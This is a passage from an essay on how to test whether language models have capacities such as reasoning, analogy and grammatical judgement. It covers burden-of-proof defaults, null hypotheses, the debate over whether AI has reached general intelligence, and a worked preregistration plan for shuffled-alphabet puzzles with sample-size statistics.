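3. **Intervene on the proposed mechanism.** If changing it does not change the answer, the model may not be using it. Other components can take over when researchers switch one off, however, so they should also test combinations. Very strong interventions need caution as well. To steer Llama's answers, Feucht and colleagues had to amplify the relevant activity tenfold, which suggests that their account is incomplete.
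4. **Predict behaviour that did not help to find the mechanism.** The change from 1995 to 1998 is a good example, because the proposed mechanism implied a particular new digit in a setting far from ordinary sums.

Researchers can also use these controls to gather evidence against a capacity. Suppose a model answers all 10,000 short sums correctly but fails on longer ones, even with room to write out its work, and that when researchers alter the activity behind one answer, only that answer changes. Suppose also that the same methods find a general circuit in a similar model that can add long numbers. The best explanation is that the first model has stored a table of answers. Someone who defends the capacity claim can reply that a general circuit may be hidden in the network, and that no search can rule out every combination of components. But this makes the claim as untestable as the claim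 that some untried prompt would bring out the ability. It becomes testable again if the defender says where the circuit is, or which change to the model would let it control the answer.

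## Who should bear the burden of proof?

When there is little evidence about whether a language model has a capacity such as reasoning, each side tends to say that the other has the burden of proof. Critics say that nobody has shown that the model can reason, and defenders say that nobody has shown that it can't. Both may be right, because the evidence may not yet settle the question.

Three different claims come up in these disputes, and each needs its own evidence:

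1. The model has the capacity.
2. The model lacks the capacity.
3. A particular obstacle caused a particular failure.

Doubting that a model can add is different from claiming that it can't. Someone who doubts it may just think the tests so far were poor. But many researchers want a default position to hold until someone refutes it. They disagree about whether to presume that the capacity is absent or present. Because the evidence is so often inconclusive, a default would decide many cases by itself, so it needs a good justification.

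### Morgan's canon

The best-known default in psychology puts the burden of proof on those who claim a higher capacity. In 1894, the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if we can explain it by one "which stands lower in the psychological scale", as *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* quotes him. His terrier could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had seen the dog hit on the movement by accident, but a visitor who hadn't might have thought it understood latches. Under his rule, we would explain a language model's correct answers by memorised text or shallow statistics wherever these are enough.

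Fitzpatrick argues in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Morgan's Canon still has a strong hold on research into animal minds despite many critiques. People often take it for a rule of simplicity, which *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* calls a misrepresentation. A lower process need not be simpler. For example, a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries, while the school method of carrying takes a few lines to describe.

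The philosopher Elliott Sober objected to Morgan's Canon that wrongly denying an animal a capacity is as much a mistake as wrongly crediting it with one, so researchers should go by the evidence alone. He has since defended Morgan's own argument for the rule, which most philosophers had thought fatally flawed, in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025). But an argument about organisms doesn't automatically carry over to language models, which have no agreed scale of lower and higher processes.

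Even if Morgan's canon applies to language models, it favours a lower process only if that process can explain the behaviour. Pfungst met this condition when he proposed that Clever Hans was watching the questioner's face, since that explained why the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A lookup table could not explain correct answers to random 20-digit sums. So a critic who relies on the canon has to name the lower process and show that it would produce the model's answers.

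### Is a missing capacity the null hypothesis?

Critics can also appeal to statistics, where a test starts from a null hypothesis and keeps it unless the data would be very unlikely if it were true. Suppose a model answers 100 two-option questions, and the null hypothesis is that the model is guessing. If the model gets 65 right, the tester rejects the null hypothesis, because a guesser would do at least this well only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the model gets 55 right, she keeps the null hypothesis, because a guesser would do at least this well about 18 per cent of the time.

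But failing to reject the null hypothesis doesn't show that the model guessed. The tester needs 59 right answers to reject guessing at the usual 5 per cent level. A model that gets 60 per cent right in the long run would score below 59 nearly four times in ten.

Psychologists who study animals usually take the absence of a capacity as the null hypothesis. They also take more care to avoid rejecting a true null hypothesis (a type I error) than keeping a false one (a type II error), typically accepting a 5 per cent risk of the first and a 20 per cent risk of the second. Together, these habits seem to make it worse to credit an animal with a capacity it lacks than to miss one it has. Andrews and Huss (2014), in *Anthropomorphism, anthropectomy, and the null hypothesis*, deny that the statistics justify this preference. They use "anthropectomy" to mean wrongly denying an animal a human quality.

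Their argument is a dilemma, which they set out most directly in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*. It turns on what "keeping" the null hypothesis means:

- **It may mean suspending judgement.** That is a milder error than making a false claim, but then the researcher may only say that she doesn't know. Nor is there a clear reason to make absence the null hypothesis. Textbooks advise choosing the dullest outcome, but some people would be amazed if apes could read minds, and others would be amazed if our closest relatives had none of our psychological abilities.
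- **It may mean accepting that the capacity is absent.** Then a type II error is a false claim too, and no better than a type I error.

Andrews and Huss complain that sceptics claim to be agnostic about animals' capacities when defending their position, but then write as if animals lack them. Their example is a 2008 article by Derek Penn, Daniel Povinelli and Keith Holyoak (Holyoak later defended GPT-3's analogies). The article ends by saying that nonhuman animals "didn't (and still don't) get it", meaning the human ability to reinterpret the world in terms of symbols and relations.

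A critic can still establish absence under this argument. With 1,000 questions instead of 100, a model that gets 60 per cent right in the long run would almost always beat the guessing standard. If the test was fair, a score near 500 would then be strong evidence against that level of ability, and the critic wouldn't need to assume absence by default.

### Null hypotheses that make claims of their own

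Chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see. Most researchers infer that chimpanzees track what others see. Povinelli and colleagues reply that chimpanzees may only follow rules about behaviour, such as expecting trouble if there is a clear line from a rival's eye to the food. They call this the null hypothesis and hold that, until someone refutes it, nobody has evidence of mind-reading in animals.

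Bausman and Halina (2018), in *Not Null Enough*, call the behaviour-rule hypothesis a pseudo-null. A real null hypothesis in such an experiment would be that the result came from things the researchers tried to control, such as the order of trials or the placing of the food. The behaviour-rule hypothesis is instead that chimpanzees have exactly the rules they need to pass the test, which is a substantive claim about their minds. Its supporters have mostly not looked for evidence of these rules, and they tend to work out what the hypothesis predicts only after seeing each result.

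Ecologists have had a similar dispute. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory explains how common different species are by chance births and deaths, immigration and the formation of new species, with no species having an advantage. In 2005, Drew Purves and Stephen Pacala built a model with strong selection that fitted the data exactly as well. Hubbell acknowledged the following year that a good fit does not show which processes are at work, but argued that it still shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants a more complex theory. If two theories predict the same data, calling one the null hypothesis favours it without evidence. Macphail's null hypothesis about vertebrate intelligence had the same weakness, although it favoured equality between species.

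The claim that a language model "only matched patterns in its training text" is often a pseudo-null. A score of 65 out of 100 rules out guessing, but it could come from either knowledge of grammar or a shortcut. Both explanations need support. McCoy and colleagues supported their explanation by predicting that models would do worse when the right answer was an unlikely piece of text.

One possible compromise is to make the hypothesis with the best evidence so far the default. *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* treats this as a step in the right direction, but argues that researchers can choose a statistical null hypothesis without treating any account of an animal's mind as the default. The guessing example works this way. A default based on evidence also risks counting the same evidence twice, once to choose the default and again to weigh the hypotheses. In the Bayesian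 example above, previous evidence affects only the starting probability, so no default is needed.

### Ascribing mental states by default

Grzankowski and colleagues would instead put the burden of proof on those who deny that a language model has mental states. They start from the problem of other minds and an example by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. If you had exchanged letters with someone all your life, you would conclude that they had a mind, even if you had never seen them. It would be arbitrary to withdraw that conclusion only because your correspondent turned out to be a machine. So when a language model seems coherent and knowledgeable, they think we may credit it with a mental state unless we find a defeater, meaning a reason to think the appearance is misleading.

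They limit this default to undemanding states, such as beliefs and desires, and don't extend it to consciousness. On some accounts, a belief is just an internal state with the right content and the right effects on behaviour.

One way to defeat such an ascription is what they call the robustness strategy:

1. If a model has a capacity, it should perform robustly on every type of task for which that capacity is enough.
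2. The model fails on some task of this type.
3. So we should have less confidence that it has the capacity, because the capacity is no longer the best explanation of its successes.

They accept that this reasoning can be sound. If a student does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests, the tutor should suspect cheating or memorised answers. But they raise several difficulties besides auxiliary factors. Critics who suspect memorisation seldom say how different a question must be from the training data to count as new. It is also hard to decide which differences from people matter. For example, people feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs, but something that lacks this discomfort might still have beliefs.

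They also point out that people make predictable mistakes even when they have the capacity in question. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the ark was Noah's. Models make a similar mistake with an old riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother, and models have given it even when told that the mother was dead. In both cases, people and models seem to give a familiar answer too quickly.

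These difficulties do little to weaken step 3, which requires only that confidence fall. In the Bayesian example, a failure on a test with an even chance of being unfair still lowered confidence from 0.5 to 0.35. Grzankowski and colleagues show that one failure rarely rules out a capacity, but they don't show that it provides no evidence against one. They also concede that "a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could provide strong evidence" against a capacity. Their default is therefore falsifiable, although they don't say how bad the pattern would have to be.

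Their own treatment of consciousness suggests how easily the default can lapse. Models learn from text in which people describe their experiences, so training may fully explain why a model describes experiences too. Copying could also explain other behaviour found in human text, such as defining a rhyme scheme, but it is a much less plausible explanation for applying that definition to a new poem. The default is therefore weaker when a model could easily produce the behaviour without the capacity, and testers have to judge this case by case.

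### Does AI already have human-level intelligence?

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the charge of anthropocentric bias. They argued that current language models are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards" if we compare them fairly and avoid that bias. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, quotes their main argument. They say we judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way.

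The four researchers sort their evidence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is ordinary conversation, and researchers had found that judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time. The next is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and the highest is revolutionary discovery. The four hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers, and that we ask no more of people.

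The commentary argues that requiring an intelligent system to have a body is anthropocentric bias. It says that people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not make him less intelligent. Two readers at Daily Nous questioned the charge. Will Conner replied that those who require a body don't require a human one. They think that general intelligence involves adapting to feedback from an environment. Daniel Story replied that the commentary itself uses a human standard, since it defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. These are good replies. A requirement is biased only if nothing but human habit supports it, and the commentary needed to show this for embodiment.

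In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) accuses the commentary of begging the question. He thinks we must settle what intelligence is before we ask how to recognise it.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more useful objection in a comment at Daily Nous:

1. A large enough lookup table could produce any typed conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent.
2. So intelligence is not just a matter of output. We infer it as the best explanation of the output.
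3. Such an inference should take account of everything we know, including how the output came about.
4. We know that people and models produce their answers in very different ways.
5. So the same answer can be good evidence of intelligence in a person and poor evidence in a model, and it isn't bias to say so.

He compares this to buying fruit. A quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing imitations. He would more readily credit a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved instead of being built by engineers, so he is not favouring humans or even life on Earth.

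The probabilities in the Bayesian example support him on steps 3 and 5. A model without the capacity passes the fair test 10 per cent of the time, and a pass raises our confidence that a model has the capacity from 0.5 to 0.90. If we learn that training on similar questions would let a model without the capacity pass 60 per cent of the time, the same pass raises our confidence only to 0.61. Defenders also use knowledge of how engineers built a model when they attribute its miscount of the r's in "strawberry" to tokens.

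But the size of the discount depends on the test. Knowing that a model learned from text is a strong reason to discount a pass on a published puzzle, but a weak reason to discount correct answers to newly made 20-digit sums. Real models also differ greatly from the lookup table. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, cite evidence that models produce text absent from their training data and have a limited capacity to memorise. Maudlin told another reader that output alone would never persuade him. That leaves room for evidence from inside a model, so his position is not unfalsifiable.

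Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus make a related point about mechanisms in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, the longer version of a response in *Nature*. They recall that pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including photographs that were new to them, but this did not show that pigeons could reason flexibly. They also cite a study in which models often agreed with people about which news sources were reliable, but used different criteria and remained confident when the evidence was weak or conflicting. Confidence without good evidence is a fault in anyone, though using different criteria is not in itself a fault, as Millière and Rathkopf would insist. Later models can prove Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrong, because a model could meet the requirements they set for general intelligence, which include reliable performance on unfamiliar problems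 and over long tasks.

### Two charges of a double standard

Each side can use the same data to accuse the other of unfair comparison. In 2023, Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatical. Half of the sentences were not, and every question was repeated ten times. The models tended to answer yes. They were wrong more than half the time about the ungrammatical sentences, and often gave different answers when a question was repeated. People did much better on the same task.

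Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that this method underestimated the models. They compared the probabilities that models gave to matched grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On this measure the models did very well, except on nested clauses like those in the sentence about the mouse, where people also did badly. Leivada, Günther and Dentella answered that the real double standard was that people had to make a judgement, while Hu's group only read off the models' probabilities. In their view, reading off probabilities overestimates what the models can do.

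Both complaints have some force, because the two methods measure different abilities. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities:

| | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Short pair | 10^-20 | 10^-22 |
| Long pair | 10^-30 | 10^-33 |

The model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each pair. But the long grammatical sentence is far less probable than the short ungrammatical one, so no single probability cut-off separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A model could therefore pass Hu's test without being able to judge sentences one at a time. It could also fail Dentella's test because it handles the question badly, as Hu and Frank found with small models.

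Dentella and colleagues had to rule out problems with the question before concluding that models can't distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and Hu and colleagues had to show that preferring the better of two sentences amounts to the ability in dispute. A fairer comparison would have both people and models choose between paired sentences and judge single ones. If the models did as well as people at choosing but worse at judging, the two research groups could agree about the results and argue only about which task should count as grammatical competence.

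### Can scepticism be unfalsifiable?

In *AI and the human mind*, another reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the human mind is a black box, since we do not know how it produces behaviour, but that language models are not, since we built them and know that they work by predicting tokens. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what they do, so we need not add intelligence to the explanation. To change his mind, he would need evidence that a system's behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone".

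No language model could supply that evidence. A model produces all its writing by predicting tokens, so the mechanism accounts for a brilliant answer as well as a foolish one. The same standard would cast doubt on human intelligence if neuroscientists ever fully worked out how the brain produces speech, yet we would surely not conclude that people had stopped being intelligent.

Grzankowski and colleagues object that explanations of this kind "retrospectively explain everything while predicting nothing". Millière and Buckner call the underlying mistake the redescription fallacy, which is to infer that because a model was trained to predict tokens, it only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The inference fails because models are later trained for other purposes, and because the goal that shaped a system does not fully describe what the system does. According to *Six misconceptions about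 large language models* (2026), treating token prediction as proof that models have no access to meaning is the mirror image of treating fluent text as proof of a human-like mind.

A sceptic can avoid the difficulty by making a narrower claim, for example that a model solves problems only by recalling similar ones. That claim predicts that the model will fail on new kinds of problem, and researchers can also look for this recall process inside the model.

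In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Guerzhoy (2026) translates sceptical arguments into computer science terms and sorts them by the proposed limit on producing human-level language. His categories make it easier to see what could refute each claim.

| Claim | Example | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No computer program can do it | Arguments from Gödel's theorems | A program that does it |
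| Doing it would take impossibly long | Jerry Fodor's argument about working out what is relevant | A program that does it in a reasonable time |
| Models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data | Iris van Rooij and colleagues' argument about human-like AI | A model that learns it from that much data |
| Models can't represent it | Comparisons of models to simple counts of word sequences | A model that does it |
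| It isn't computation at all | The claim that text alone can never teach meaning | Perhaps an argument, but no output |

Guerzhoy finds that the arguments in the bottom row are hard to state exactly, and that many of the others are about learning. Mistakes are easier to find in an exact argument. For example, Van Rooij and colleagues offered a formal proof that machine learning could not feasibly produce human-like AI, and Guerzhoy was able to point out that they had proved only that some functions are unlearnable, not that human language is one of them.

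Some sceptical claims have led to experiments. Noam Chomsky and others said that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in 2024 by training small models on scrambled versions of English, and the models learned them less well than ordinary English.

Hedging can make a sceptic's claim hard to refute, just as it does a defender's. Guerzhoy separates the claim that language is uncomputable from the claim that it *may* be. The hedged version is about as hard to refute as the "persistent possibility" that something other than a missing capacity caused a failure. The term "human-level" is also a loophole, because sceptics disagree about whether any version of the Turing test would show that a model is human-level. A sceptic who rejects every proposed test after a model passes it is acting like a defender who blames a new obstacle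 after every failure.

### Who has to explain a particular failure?

A critic who infers from a failure that a model lacks a capacity should first check for obstacles already known to affect similar models, such as an unfamiliar answer format. She need not rule out obstacles that nobody has named, since that would be endless. If a defender names another obstacle, he has to give a reason to think it was present and say what result should change without it. After that, the critic can't rely on the failure until someone tests the model without the obstacle. In the argument over Apple's puzzles, Lawsen met this burden for the impossible river crossings, which Shojaee and colleagues had to remove, but not for the output limit.

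How much evidence to demand also depends on what people will do with the answer. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, whom Bausman and Halina quote, compared the choice to a court's, where the consequences determine whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. Overestimating a model can lead people to trust it with decisions it cannot make well, while underestimating it can leave them unprepared for harm it can do. These risks are reasons for caution, but they don't make a capacity any more or less likely to exist. A hospital can refuse to let a model choose drug doses until it passes strict tests, without claiming that the model can't choose them.

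## Could explanations for failure be fixed before the test is run?

A defender who has to list the possible obstacles before a test cannot invent a new one after each failure. The critic also has to say beforehand what score would persuade her that the model has the capacity. There seems to be no published proposal for doing this with language models' failures, though it would be easy to overlook one. But researchers in natural language processing have argued for several years about whether to preregister their studies, and much of that argument applies here.

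### Recording the plan first

Preregistration means publicly recording hypotheses, tests and decision rules before collecting the data. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the modern practice to the 1970s, when Martin Johnson, the editor of a new parapsychology journal, introduced it to make experiments more rigorous. It has since become common in medicine and psychology. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) proposed it for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language software, and reported that only four papers in the field's main archive mentioned it.

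A researcher can preregister a study by submitting a dated online form that states her hypothesis, what she will measure, how much data she will collect and how she will analyse it. She may depart from the plan if she reports the change and gives her reasons. The record separates confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated beforehand, from exploratory research, which looks for patterns and suggests hypotheses. Without it, a researcher can notice a pattern in her results and present it as a prediction.

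Van Miltenburg and colleagues drafted questions for preregistration forms, including "What kinds of errors do you expect to find?" Answering this comes close to registering an explanation of failure, but a researcher could list mistakes without saying what would cause them or what should happen if she removed the cause.

Van Miltenburg and colleagues also recommend registered reports. Reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, and the journal promises to publish the results, whatever they are, if the researchers follow the plan. In a test of a language model, reviewers could then object to a confusing answer format before anyone knew whether the objection would help the model's defenders or its critics. In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues knew of no NLP journal that offered registered reports.

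A plan is less useful if researchers report only some of their attempts. In *The Refutability Gap*, Mossel (2026) argued in January that claims of reasoning and scientific discovery by language models fail Popper's test of refutability, partly because data on failed attempts are missing. This omission may make the models look more capable than they are. In the June revision, Mossel states that without access to all the attempts, nobody can evaluate claims that language models make research more efficient. There, Mossel also asks researchers to publish the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself, and a full log of the prompts and responses that led to the discovery. The log would not fully resolve Mossel's complaint, because it could leave out conversations that led nowhere.

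Mossel discusses claims of success, but unreported attempts also distort arguments about failure. A defender might try 50 prompts and publish only the one that worked, while a critic might try 50 kinds of puzzle and publish only the one the model failed. Readers need to know about the other 49 attempts in both cases.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden circle with large plastic eyes tried and failed to climb a hill. Then either a helper pushed it to the top or a hinderer pushed it to the bottom. Infants of six and ten months tended to reach for the helper, and the researchers concluded that infants judge others by how they treat third parties. They had also tested whether infants simply liked upward movement, and found no preference when the circle had no eyes and never moved by itself.

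Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, noticed that the climber had bounced up and down after reaching the top, and suspected that infants liked the bouncing. They varied the timing of the bouncing and stated what each explanation predicted.

| When the climber bounced | Prediction if infants judge helpfulness | Prediction if infants like bouncing | Infants who chose the helper |
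|---|---|---|---|
| At the top, with the helper | Helper | Helper | 12 of 16 |
| At the bottom, with the hinderer | Helper | Hinderer | 4 of 16 |
| Both times | Helper | No preference | 8 of 16 |

The results fitted the bouncing explanation in all three conditions, so Hamlin needed an auxiliary explanation. The climber's eyes always pointed uphill in the original show, but in the version by Scarf and colleagues the pupils were loose and often pointed downhill. So the infants may not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top, in which case they had no reason to see the push as help.

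Hamlin (2015) tested this with two new films in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*. In one, the climber looked uphill but did not bounce, and 19 of 25 infants chose the helper. In the other, it bounced at the top but its eyes were loose, and only 12 of 25 did. The bouncing explanation had predicted the opposite pattern. It also failed on one of Scarf's own films, in which the climber bounced at the top but only 9 of 24 infants chose the helper.

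Hamlin's explanation had passed a test that it could have failed, but larger studies then cast doubt on the original finding. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone followed detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. Hamlin, Schlingloff and Tatone then joined dozens of other researchers in a preregistered study at 37 laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, 2024) analysed the choices of 567 infants from that study. Among those who saw the climber helped and hindered, 49 per cent chose the helper, no different from chance. With so many infants, a preference as strong as 19 out of 25 would have been very hard to miss.

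This study had something in common with adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a test together and agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Agreeing on what a failure would mean is the harder part. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, write that it was difficult to tell whether the study's result reflected the infants' abilities, the puppet show or something else, such as the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2026, *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reported a preference for helpers in a different story, about a ball. It suggested that this story may produce a larger effect, and that where infants look may be a more sensitive measure than what they reach for.

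Preregistration and a large sample made it hard to dismiss the negative result as chance or selective reporting, but they did not identify its cause. A second task that infants of that age normally pass could help identify it. If infants tested during the pandemic failed that task too, pandemic conditions would be a likely cause. If they passed it, the pandemic would be a poor explanation for their choices in the hill task.

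In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Mitchell recommends this exchange of experiments as an example for AI evaluators. They also have an advantage over psychologists. An infant who has watched one version of the show may react differently to the next, but a tester can give a language model the same puzzle with and without an obstacle in separate conversations, and nothing carries over from the first to the second.

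### A plan for the shuffled alphabet

The following procedure is an illustration, not an established method. It uses letter-string puzzles in a shuffled alphabet because defenders of GPT-4 attributed its failures on these puzzles to trouble with counting.

1. **Name the factor.** The defender says that the model fails because it cannot tell how far apart two letters are in an unfamiliar alphabet.
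2. **Say how to remove it without supplying the answer.** The tester will print each letter's position beside it: x1 y2 l3 k4 w5 b6 f7, and so on.
3. **Predict the results with and without the capacity.** With the numbers printed, a model that can reason by analogy should solve 80 per cent of the puzzles, and one that cannot should solve at most 40 per cent.
4. **Add a control task that needs only the blamed factor.** The tester will ask how many places separate two letters, with no puzzle to solve, both with and without the printed numbers.
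5. **Limit the prompts and the computation.** The model will get one wording of the instructions, one attempt per puzzle, up to 2,000 tokens of written reasoning, and no programs.
6. **Fix the verdict rule.** The tester will give 100 new puzzles with the numbers printed. A score of 60 or more will count for the capacity, and a lower score against it.

For step 1, the defender can draw on failures in people and animals. Millière and Rathkopf mention animals that fail a mirror test of self-recognition only because they have no motive to remove a visible mark, and bilingual children who stumble over words in one language because words from the other intrude. They also suggest that counting may hinder models more than people in these puzzles because people can look back at the printed alphabet to keep their place.

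The two sides are most likely to disagree about step 2. In the earlier example, *q a h v* changes to *q a h m*, and the solver has to change *k w b f* in the same way. The printed numbers show that *v* is 16, *m* is 18 and *f* is 7. The model must still work out that the last letter moved two places and apply that change to *f*. If the tester wrote "move the last letter two places", she would supply the relation that the puzzle asks the model to find. A critic who thinks that even the printed numbers give away part of the reasoning should say so before the test and propose another aid, because objecting only after the model passes would be as ad hoc as a defender's new excuse for a failure.

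The figures of 80 and 40 per cent are invented, but a real tester would have to justify hers. She could base the higher one on the model's score for similar puzzles in the ordinary alphabet, and the lower one on how many puzzles a crude rule would solve. For example, a program that always moved the last letter one place would solve every puzzle that required only that change, so such puzzles should make up no more than 40 of the 100.

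The control task shows whether this model had trouble counting and whether the printed numbers solved the problem. The tester should also register a passing score for the control, such as 90 per cent.

| Distance question without numbers | Distance question with numbers | Puzzles with numbers | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | 60 or more | Evidence for the capacity. Trouble with counting probably caused the earlier failures |
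| Fails | Passes | Fewer than 60 | Evidence against the capacity. Trouble with counting does not excuse the result |
| Passes | Passes | Any score | The model could already judge distances, so the counting explanation is wrong |
| Fails | Fails | Fewer than 60 | No verdict, because the aid did not work |

A plan should cover every combination of results, including odd ones. For instance, if the model failed the distance question even with the numbers but solved most of the puzzles, that would show it did not need to answer such questions to reason by analogy. The counting explanation would then be wrong, even though the model had passed.

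The limits in step 5 prevent the defender from asking for another prompt or more computation after a failure. If he thinks 2,000 tokens are too few, he can ask for more before the test. Without such limits, costs can grow very large. Mitchell reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5 per cent on a set of abstract puzzles at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle.

### How many puzzles are enough?

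Suppose the model's overall success rate is p and the puzzles are independent, so that, given p, success on one does not make success on another more likely. The probability of exactly k correct answers out of 100 is then C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k puzzles from 100. To find how often the verdict would be wrong, we add the probabilities of all the scores that would produce a wrong verdict.

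- A model that lacks the capacity and has a 40 per cent success rate would score 60 or more with a probability of about 0.00004, or 1 in 24,000.
- A model that has the capacity and an 80 per cent success rate would score below 60 with a probability of about 0.0000013, or 1 in 770,000.

Both errors are therefore rarer than 1 in 10,000. The test is severe for both sides, since each prediction would almost certainly fail if it were false.

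These figures hold only if the answers are independent. Suppose the tester saves effort by using only ten alphabets, with ten puzzles each. If the model misreads one alphabet, it may get all ten puzzles in that alphabet wrong. In the extreme case, the model gets either all or none of each alphabet's puzzles right, so 100 answers contain no more information than ten.

A standard formula covers the cases in between. If there are m puzzles per alphabet and r is the correlation between answers for the same alphabet, then 100 puzzles are worth about 100 / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If m is 10 and r is 1/3, this gives 100 / 4 = 25.

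| Equivalent number of independent puzzles | Score needed | Chance of passing without the capacity | Chance of failing with the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0.00004 | 0.000001 |
| 25 | 15 | 0.034 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

With only ten independent results, about one in six models that lack the capacity would pass the test. The tester can mostly avoid this problem by shuffling a new alphabet for every puzzle.

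A single cut-off would also count a score of 60 for the capacity and a score of 59 against it, though neither score fits either prediction (80 or 40 per cent). The tester could instead register that scores from 51 to 69 leave the question open. With 100 independent puzzles, a model that fitted either prediction would score in that range less than 2 per cent of the time, so such a score would suggest that both predictions were wrong.

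### Obstacles that nobody listed

van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that researchers cannot foresee everything, and this affects how much a failure should count. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that some unlisted obstacle would make even a capable model fail. If the tester began with a confidence of 0.5 that the model had the capacity, a failure would lower it to about 0.09 instead of almost zero. That is still strong evidence against the capacity, but it is much weaker than the error rate of 1 in 770,000 suggests.

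A more general control would reduce the risk. The tester could use the same alphabets, instructions and answer format in puzzles that only require the model to remove a repeated letter. If the model solved nearly all of these, its failures on the original puzzles could not be explained by an obstacle that affected both kinds, even one nobody had thought of. Roger Thomas's experiment on oddness in rats relied on the same idea.

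### Can a tester rehearse in secret?

Researchers must register a drug trial before they treat the first patient. Tests of language models have no such clear starting point, as Søgaard and colleagues observe of NLP research in general. A tester could run the whole experiment in an afternoon and then register the results as predictions. Testers can also easily repeat the experiment. In the version worth 25 independent puzzles, a model that lacked the capacity would pass only 3.4 per cent of the time. But if a tester secretly ran that version 20 times with fresh puzzles, the model would have an even chance of passing at least once.

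One remedy is to create the scored puzzles after registration. The two sides could agree on a program that shuffles the alphabet and seed it with numbers from a public lottery drawn the following week. Neither side could then try out prompts on those puzzles in advance. They could still practice on other shuffled alphabets, but a prompt that happened to suit those would have no special advantage on the scored puzzles.

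Søgaard and colleagues object that if researchers must register studies before the data exist, each dataset can support only one registered study, and few NLP papers introduce new data. This is a serious problem for tests that experts have to write by hand. It matters less for shuffled alphabets, because a program can generate as many as researchers need.

New puzzles also guard against memorised answers, since a company may train its next model on published test questions. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to arrange 26 letters, so a new random alphabet is almost certain to be absent from the training data. A later model may still have practised on other puzzles of the same type. Its success would then show that it can solve puzzles in shuffled alphabets, but would be weaker evidence that it can reason by analogy in general.

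If a program cannot generate the test questions, testers can keep some of them secret. Mitchell describes how François Chollet wrote 1,000 puzzles for his test of abstract reasoning, published 800 and kept 200 for private evaluation. Secrecy is hard to maintain with commercial models, because testing them means sending the questions to the companies that run them.

### Models that change or disappear

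Mossel notes that companies continually update their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. If the company updates the model between the test without the printed numbers and the test with them, the score could improve for reasons that have nothing to do with counting. The plan should therefore specify the exact model version and require both kinds of test to be run on the same day, mixed in random order. It should also specify what happens if the company withdraws the model halfway through, for example that there will be no verdict.

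Testers can avoid most of these problems by using a model they can download and keeping a copy. But the debate is often about commercial models that nobody outside the company can download. For these models, the verdict applies only to the version named in the plan, so a later version needs its own test.

### Would a fixed list stifle discovery?

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One of them, Socart, argues that researchers often want to understand how a model behaves and have no hypothesis to register. Socart's example is a study by Telmo Pires and colleagues, who found that what a multilingual model had learned carried over best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have known in advance which similarities would matter. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric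 Loken, who similarly say of their own research that their most important hypotheses "could never have been formulated ahead of time".

The same is true of auxiliary factors. Someone had to study models' mistakes before anyone could suspect that counting was a problem. Preregistration would do harm if it discouraged people from looking for such factors, but it doesn't have to, because exploratory work can go unregistered. Millière and Rathkopf recommend an iterative approach, in which researchers revise their ideas about a model's capacities as they learn more. Researchers can register a plan for one round and write a different plan for the next.

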